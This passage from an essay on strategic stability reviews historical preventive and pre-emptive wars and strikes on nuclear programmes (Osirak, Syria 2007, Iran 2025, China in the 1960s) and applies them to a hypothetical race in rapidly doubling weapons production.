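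Van Evera, like Schelling, thinks a first strike is most tempting when arsenals are small. By that reasoning, 1950 was especially dangerous because the Soviet Union had only about five bombs to destroy. The United States had a 60-to-1 advantage in forces but did not attack. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) claims more broadly that no American president who faced the prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe.

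### The German fleet and the danger zone

Before the First World War, Britain had the world's largest navy and Germany was building one to challenge it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme from 1897, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would risk its command of the sea by fighting it. He knew that Germany would first pass through what he called a *danger zone*, when its fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a British attack.

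His fear had some basis. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the new head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet. He meant a surprise attack in peacetime, like the one in 1807, when Britain bombarded Copenhagen and took the Danish navy. The king told Fisher he must be mad. Fisher raised the idea again in 1908, but it never became British policy. Rumours of such a plan still frightened Germans, and in early 1907 a false report that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the naval port of Kiel.

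Britain chose to build more ships. It could see most German ships under construction, and each large battleship took two or three years to finish, so Parliament had time to respond. In 1909 the government ordered eight in a single year. By August 1914 Britain had 29 of the new, heavily armed battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, a force ratio of 1.7.

One change during the Anglo-German naval race resembles the start of fast production. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much better than earlier battleships that both navies had to start building again from almost nothing. Britain's large stock of older ships became much less valuable, and a German lead became easier to imagine. But Britain still had the bigger shipyards, and it used them to build the new ships.

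### How often fear leads to war

Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared decline, and its main fear was of Russia. The RAND study *Striking First* (Mueller 2006) says German leaders thought Russia's rapid industrialisation would soon make it too strong to defeat. They overestimated how fast Russia was growing. With fast weapons production, a similar mistake could be much larger.

Mueller and his colleagues list eight wars between major powers since 1792 that began partly because a state wanted to prevent its relative decline:

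- France against Austria in 1792
- Prussia against Austria in 1866 and against France in 1870
- Japan against Russia in 1904
- Germany against Russia in 1914
- Britain and France against Germany in 1939
- Germany against the Soviet Union in 1941
- Japan against the United States in 1941

Rendall and colleagues, writing about an AI race, are therefore right that states have fought preventive wars over a rival's expected advantage. Attacking early did not reliably bring victory. The state that started the war won the first four of these eight wars, but Germany and Japan lost the wars they started in 1914 and 1941, and France fell within a year of declaring war in 1939. All eight began before anyone had nuclear weapons.

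Pre-emptive wars are much rarer. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter defined a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Mueller is stricter, calling Israel's attack arguably the only clear case in the past century.

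Reiter thinks the political cost of striking first helps explain why such wars are so rare. Israel, for example, faced a similar decision twice. In 1967 it struck first and destroyed much of the Arab air forces on the ground. In October 1973 it again learned that an attack was coming, but its government decided not to strike first because the political costs outweighed a considerable military advantage. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days and then stopped the attack.

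*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. It examines 79 major wars since Napoleon and estimates that 19 to 33 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive, depending on the classification, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The two counts are compatible because Reiter left out preventive wars. If both are roughly right, fear of future weakness has caused several times as many wars as fear of an imminent attack.

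The main objection to Reiter's count is that it covers only wars, so it can't show how often crises led to pre-emptive war. Suppose that since 1816 leaders had faced only ten crises in which they expected an attack and saw a large advantage in striking first. If three of those crises ended in pre-emptive war, the risk in such a crisis was 30 per cent, even though only 4 per cent of all wars were pre-emptive. Fast production might make such crises more common.

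Deterrence may also have kept the number of pre-emptive wars low. During the Cold War both superpowers spent heavily on submarines, hardened silos and other ways of making a first strike pointless, partly because they feared that one might otherwise be tempting. If those precautions worked, the lack of pre-emptive wars doesn't show that they were unnecessary. States planning an attack also try to hide it, as Mueller points out, so their victims often get no chance to pre-empt. Reiter's figure is therefore weak evidence about rivals whose forces would not survive a surprise attack, though none of this shows that fear alone makes war likely.

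### Bombing a nuclear programme

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel than whole wars to an attack on A's first factory, because in both, the attacker wants to stop weapons from being built. Three cases show how much time such attacks gain and what they risk.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Iran had tried and failed to destroy it the year before. Mueller writes that the raid set the Iraqi weapons programme back by years, but Iraq rebuilt it in secret, with backup facilities. The United States learned how large the programme had become only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had expected to need another raid within a few years, but the rebuilt programme no longer had an obvious target.

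Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one. If so, the raid delayed the reactor but may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed eventually stopped the programme. Iraq could do little to retaliate in 1981 because it was already at war with Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel. By 1991 it had such missiles, and it fired about forty at Israel that year.

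In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities but didn't use them. Israel stayed officially silent about the raid until 2018, which let the Syrian government avoid admitting the loss. No one has found evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor. The raid therefore appears to have worked, although the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have stopped the programme anyway.

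Iran was a much larger target. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on three sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. The estimates differ partly because Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for bombs, and inspectors could no longer confirm where it was.

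Iran retaliated by firing more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people, and by attacking an American base in Qatar. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger war, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran fired at Israel and several Gulf states. Outsiders can no longer tell how quickly Iran would have recovered from the 2025 attack if its enemies had left it alone.

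| Target | Time the attack gained | Could the target retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Years on the reactor, but perhaps none on a bomb | Hardly at all |
| Syria, 2007 | No known revival since | Yes, but it chose not to |
| Iran, 2025 | Estimates from a few months to two years | Yes, and it did |

The attackers did best in Syria, where the most important part of the programme was in one building and the victim could pretend that little had happened. Iran had spread out and buried its sites, and it knew how to rebuild. Mueller concludes that limited damage usually won't remove such a threat, and that eliminating it would require occupying the country. An attack can still make sense if the attacker needs only a delay, for example because it expects a hostile government to fall soon.

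A successful attack may also frighten other, weaker states into giving up their nuclear programmes, while stronger ones may decide that they need nuclear weapons and hide the work better. In a race between factories, B's attack on A could lead a third state to build underground from the start.

### The decisions not to strike China

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson describe how President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1963 about joint action against the programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The next year a State Department study concluded that an attack would probably only delay a Chinese bomb, and that the bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of attacking.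 In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it had an enormous army near several American allies. The United States also couldn't be sure it had found every important site. Much the same reasons had counted against attacking the Soviet Union fifteen years earlier.

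The United States lost little by waiting because China's arsenal grew slowly. Norris and Kristensen estimate that China had about 200 warheads in 1980, sixteen years after its first test. If China had started with one warhead and doubled its arsenal every month, it would have passed 200 in eight months, and the State Department's advice might have been very different.

The Soviet Union had its own chance in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Americans made clear that they opposed the idea. China agreed to talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

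By then China had perhaps fifty warheads and few ways to deliver them. That arsenal may have been enough to deter the Soviet Union, which had thousands, or the Soviet government may have meant only to frighten China into negotiating. If so, the threat worked, and the lack of an attack is weak evidence that fifty warheads can deter a superpower.

### Slow build-ups and missing cases

None of these governments faced a large industry that doubled in months. The American stockpile doubled about every six and a half months from 1947 to 1949, but it started at 13 bombs. Over the 1950s it doubled every 20 months on average, and fleets and reactors grew more slowly still. Governments could argue for years without losing their chance to act. American officials discussed China's programme for well over a year before its first test. If factories had doubled every month, one would have become more than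 4,000 in that time.

Faster production might make governments more willing to attack, because they would lose more by waiting, but a partial strike would also gain them less time. We can't tell from past cases which effect would matter more, because production was too slow for either to be strong.

Historical cases also can't show how often states attack when they fear a rival's rise. Attacks like Pearl Harbor are well known, but a government that never thought of attacking leaves little evidence. Suppose there were eight preventive wars and eight well-documented decisions not to attack. States would seem to attack half the time. If there were also eighty shifts in power that no government thought worth fighting over, the real rate would be about 8 per cent.

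Nuclear programmes show the same problem. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and no rival bombed any of their programmes before the first weapon was ready. Iraq and Syria, whose programmes Israel did bomb, never got one. That might mean bombing works, or that attackers choose weak countries whose programmes were likely to fail anyway. Mueller and his colleagues chose their own twelve cases for their relevance to American policy, and they warn readers not to calculate rates from them.

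The record is also missing some attacks. Sabotage can look like an ordinary breakdown, and a successful covert attack may stay secret for decades. So states may have used minor sabotage against rivals' weapons more often than the known cases show, even if those cases overstate how often fear of a rival has led to open war.
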